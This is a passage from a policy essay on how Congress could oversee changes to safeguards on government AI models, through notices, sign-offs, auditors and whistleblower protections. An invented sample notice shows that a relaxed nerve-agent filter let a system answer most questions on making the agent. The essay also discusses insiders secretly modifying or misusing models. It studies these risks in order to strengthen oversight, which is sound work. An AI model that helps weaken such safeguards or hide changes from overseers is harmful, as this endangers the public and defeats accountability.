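Patel replies that these models assume separate, identifiable actions. An AI system in a command post may run day and night, so Congress would have to decide which of its outputs deserve a notice. This objection is strong against reporting every important *use* of AI, but much weaker against reporting changes to safeguards, because each change has a date, someone who asked for it, and effects that can be measured by comparing the system before and after.

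The committees could still receive far too many notices to read. If eight suppliers each adjusted five government versions once a week, they would send 2,080 notices a year, most of them about trivial changes. Congress could require individual notices only for a short list of subjects, such as weapons of mass destruction, hacking, targeting and surveillance of Americans, and for any cut in monitoring or any retraining that reduces refusals. All other changes would go in the register and be counted in a quarterly total. This would probably work as long as Congress wrote the list, because agencies allowed to decide which changes were "significant" would tend to find few.

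A notice filed after a model is changed doesn't delay the change, so medics who urgently need a filter relaxed don't have to wait for the paperwork. Some officials will object that paperwork in wartime leads to deaths, and this objection is more serious when a change needs approval first.

Legislators also need staff who can understand the disclosures they receive. Toh and Ayoub write that budget cuts, including the closure of Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, have left members relying on industry groups and experts with a stake in the outcome. They propose a staff of science and technology experts, and Deeks suggests a Joint Committee on Artificial Intelligence with permanent staff. Either would help, but notices should still be clear to a committee aide who has never trained a model.

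### A notice for one relaxed filter

One page could be enough to notify the armed services committees that a supplier relaxed a nerve agent filter for military medics in March. All the details below are invented.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Classification | Secret, except the public line |
| Dates | Changed March 12; notice sent March 16 |
| System | Medical assistant, version 4, on the command's classified network; fingerprints of the old and new settings attached |
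| What changed | The supplier loosened the filter on nerve agents. The weights, instructions and monitoring stayed the same |
| Reason | The filter was blocking medics' questions about treating casualties |
| Who can use it | 60 accounts, all belonging to medical staff |
| Who approved it | The command's surgeon; the supplier's account manager; a cleared member of the supplier's safety staff |
| Refusals on treatment questions | 84 of 100 before, 3 of 100 after |
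| Refusals on making or spreading nerve agents | 96 of 100 before, 17 of 100 after |
| End date | June 10, unless the same people renew it |
| Public line | "A supplier changed a safeguard on a government AI model this quarter." |

The two rows on refusals are the most important part of the notice. The medics wanted help treating casualties and got it, but the system now also answers 83 of 100 questions about making or spreading the poison. An aide with no technical training could see that the change went further than needed and ask why the supplier hadn't written a narrower filter. Without the form, perhaps nobody would have tested the second set of questions.

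The notice contains no patient details, prompts or locations. If even the command's name were too sensitive for the whole committee, the agency could send the notice only to the members who already receive details of special access programs.

The public line wouldn't identify the supplier, the agency or the subject. The government would publish it with the quarter's other changes, so that a foreign government couldn't match a change to the start of an operation. A voter would learn very little from one line, but if the quarterly total jumped from two to 40, reporters and members of Congress outside the committees would know to ask about it. An official who hid a change would also have to publish a false total.

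Patel points out that the government has published redacted opinions of the secret court that oversees foreign intelligence surveillance, including details of programs it had hidden for years. A bare count is far less revealing than a court opinion, so any objection from officials that even a count reveals too much seems weak.

### Sign-off inside the developer

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), which examines how companies use their own unreleased models, describes an executive who gives himself and a few trusted researchers unrestricted access to the company's next system. Without oversight, members of the group could gradually use it to gain power. The same group could also send a government a version that nobody else at the company knew about.

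A required second signature from a cleared member of the safety staff, independent of government sales, would make undisclosed modification harder, especially if the software that delivers models blocked new weights or filter settings that lacked both signatures. Without that block, the rule would depend on compliance by the executive it is supposed to restrain.

Delay matters more here because the approval comes before the change. A developer could keep cleared approvers on call at all hours, as hospitals do with surgeons. It could also let one person approve an urgent change, which would expire after 48 hours unless a second person agreed. With these measures, the delay in wartime should be small for a filter and negligible for retraining, since preparing and testing new weights takes far longer than getting approval.

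Internal sign-off is a weak check when the whole company wants to please the customer. A small firm with one large defense contract might approve every request, so the notice has to go to someone outside the company.

### Exceptions in writing

A contract could make exceptions valid only if the parties put them in writing, gave them an end date and copied them to the register, which would rule out exceptions granted by phone. Toh and Ayoub suggest similar limits for agencies that want to waive the government's own AI safeguards. They would allow waivers only for specific and serious national security reasons, for at most a year, and with a plan to bring the system back into compliance.

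The Pentagon's purchasing rules already bar it from awarding contracts to companies that make employees sign confidentiality agreements preventing them from lawfully reporting waste, fraud or abuse to the department's investigators (DFARS, *Scope of subpart*). Congress could add a similar ban for companies that hide an exception, since losing future contracts would hurt a large supplier more than most fines.

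A supplier that insists on openness might lose the work to one that doesn't. Vincent reports that the Pentagon left Anthropic out of its May agreements for classified networks. Employees can feel this competitive pressure too. Albergotti found that some OpenAI employees wanted the military to have their product partly so that xAI's Grok wouldn't gain an advantage.

This is a strong objection to voluntary promises and to state laws that apply only to certain developers, but it fails if federal law puts the duty on the agency. The agency would then have to file the same notice whichever company it bought from, and when its own engineers removed the refusals from a model they had downloaded for free.

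### Who audits, and who might capture them?

Deeks proposes a board of experts with access to classified information, perhaps modeled on the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent executive-branch body that reviews counterterrorism programs. Patel considers this kind of oversight critical. The existing board has some relevant experience, including a report on facial recognition at airports, but she says it would need a much broader mission and more resources to cover national security AI.

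Such auditors could choose versions from the register, check their fingerprints against the running files, and test whether the changes did what the notices described. Private auditors might do some of this work. Lau and colleagues report that a House draft from June 2026, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would require the largest developers to undergo outside audits twice a year, with penalties of up to $1 million a day for breaking its rules. But an auditor who visits only the developer wouldn't see changes an agency made to a model after delivery.

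The hardest objection to answer is that overseers can come under the control of the people they oversee. In January 2025, President Trump removed three members of the privacy board, which left it without a quorum. Patel notes that the chief AI officers at security agencies have to promote AI as well as check it. Congress may also be reluctant to investigate, because both parties see AI as essential to competing with China. Deeks hopes that technology companies will provide another check, but Patel doubts they will, because they have pushed hard to sell AI to the same agencies.

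Patel's remedies include minimum staffing levels set by law and direct reporting lines from an agency's internal overseers to the committees. Sending each notice to the senior members of both parties would also help, because the majority couldn't ignore it without the minority knowing. These measures would make capture harder, but they can't force anyone to act on a notice. If a president's allies ran the agency, the board and both chambers of Congress, even perfect notices might change nothing, and an employee might be the only person willing to raise the alarm.

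### Lawful channels for a cleared engineer

An AI company's engineer at a combatant command might learn that a colleague has relaxed a filter without telling anyone. The U.S. Code protects employees of defense contractors who report certain problems to a member of Congress, a congressional committee's staff, an inspector general, the GAO, the Justice Department or a court. The list also includes Pentagon officials who oversee contracts and people in the employee's own company whose job includes investigating misconduct, but it doesn't include journalists.

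To be protected, the engineer must reasonably believe that the information shows a problem such as gross mismanagement of a contract, an abuse of authority, a related violation of law, or "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety". An untested change to a nerve agent filter might count as such a danger. A lawful change that nobody mentioned to Congress probably wouldn't qualify. But if Congress required notice, failing to give it would break the law, and an engineer who reported the failure would have a much stronger claim to protection.

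An engineer who loses their job over such a report has three years to complain to the inspector general, who normally has 180 days to investigate. The agency's head can order the company to reinstate the engineer with back pay and legal costs. If that fails, the engineer can sue and ask for a jury trial. An employment agreement can't waive these rights. But the law doesn't change the rules on handling secrets, so the engineer can still share classified details only with someone who has clearance, and only in a secure place.

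The protection has at least two weak points. First, it applies to work under a "contract", which the law defines as one awarded by the head of an agency. The law doesn't mention "other transaction" agreements, which the Pentagon used for its 2025 deals with OpenAI and Anthropic, so a company could argue that its engineers on those deals weren't covered. Second, the law allows a reprisal if an official with the proper authority orders it and leaves the company no choice. The bill on reprisals ordered by federal employees, which the Senate passed in May, would amend this part of the code, according to the Congressional Record.

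### Intelligence contractors

The same engineer would lose most of these rights when working at the NSA, because the defense contractor law excludes intelligence agencies. The law also doesn't protect employees of those agencies' contractors when they disclose what they learned on intelligence work.

A separate law covers intelligence contractors. The version in *Whistleblowing Statutory Protections*, a 2018 collection from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, protects reports to the director, the relevant inspectors general, the agency's head and the congressional intelligence committees or their members. The law now also protects reports to supervisors, according to the U.S. Code's *Prohibited personnel practices in the intelligence community*. The 2018 list omits the armed services committees and the GAO, although either might be investigating the model. A contractor's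 employee must also have evidence of "gross mismanagement", while ordinary mismanagement is enough for a government employee.

Losing a security clearance can end a career in classified work. Since 2018, the ban on revoking clearances in retaliation has covered contractors' staff. Enforcement is less generous than for defense contractors. ODNI's *What Are My IC Protections?* tells employees to complain first to their agency's inspector general. They then have 60 days to request a panel of three other inspectors general, but the intelligence community's inspector general decides whether to convene one. The panel has 270 days to rule. The guide doesn't describe a right to a jury trial.

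*Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protections* (Congressional Research Service, 2019) describes a procedure, created in 1998, for employees who want Congress to know about an "urgent concern." They start by reporting it to an inspector general. The Congressional Research Service (2021) listed questions that many members of Congress still had about the system, including whether an intelligence inspector general could handle a complaint about someone outside the intelligence community. That question is important here because the person who hid the change may be an executive at an AI company.

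### What state laws and new bills would add

California's SB 53 protects AI company employees whose work involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who only connects models to an agency's software may not qualify. The employee must also believe that the company has broken SB 53 or poses a danger that meets the law's threshold for catastrophic risk. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, say that threshold is too high. They add that most state whistleblower laws protect only reports of illegal acts, though New York's is an exception. No state can authorize an engineer to show classified test results to its attorney general.

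The leading federal proposal, Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would protect people who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if no law forbids the conduct. Grassley and Senator Chris Coons offered nearly the same text as an amendment to the annual defense bill in June 2026. Grassley tried to pass the act by unanimous consent in late September, but it was still pending in early November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

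Its standard would suit an engineer who had seen a lawful but reckless change. It might also reduce the financial pressure to keep quiet. In 2024, OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in shares by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticize the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. Sayidali and colleagues praise the proposals for barring contracts that force employees to take future disputes to private arbitration.

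The act might keep the AI company from retaliating against an engineer inside the NSA, but if the agency itself retaliated, the engineer would still depend on the intelligence rules. Congress could let intelligence contractors go to court, as defense contractors can, with a judge examining the secret evidence in private. It could also let them report model changes to the armed services committees and the GAO. Neither step would give an uncleared person access to a secret.
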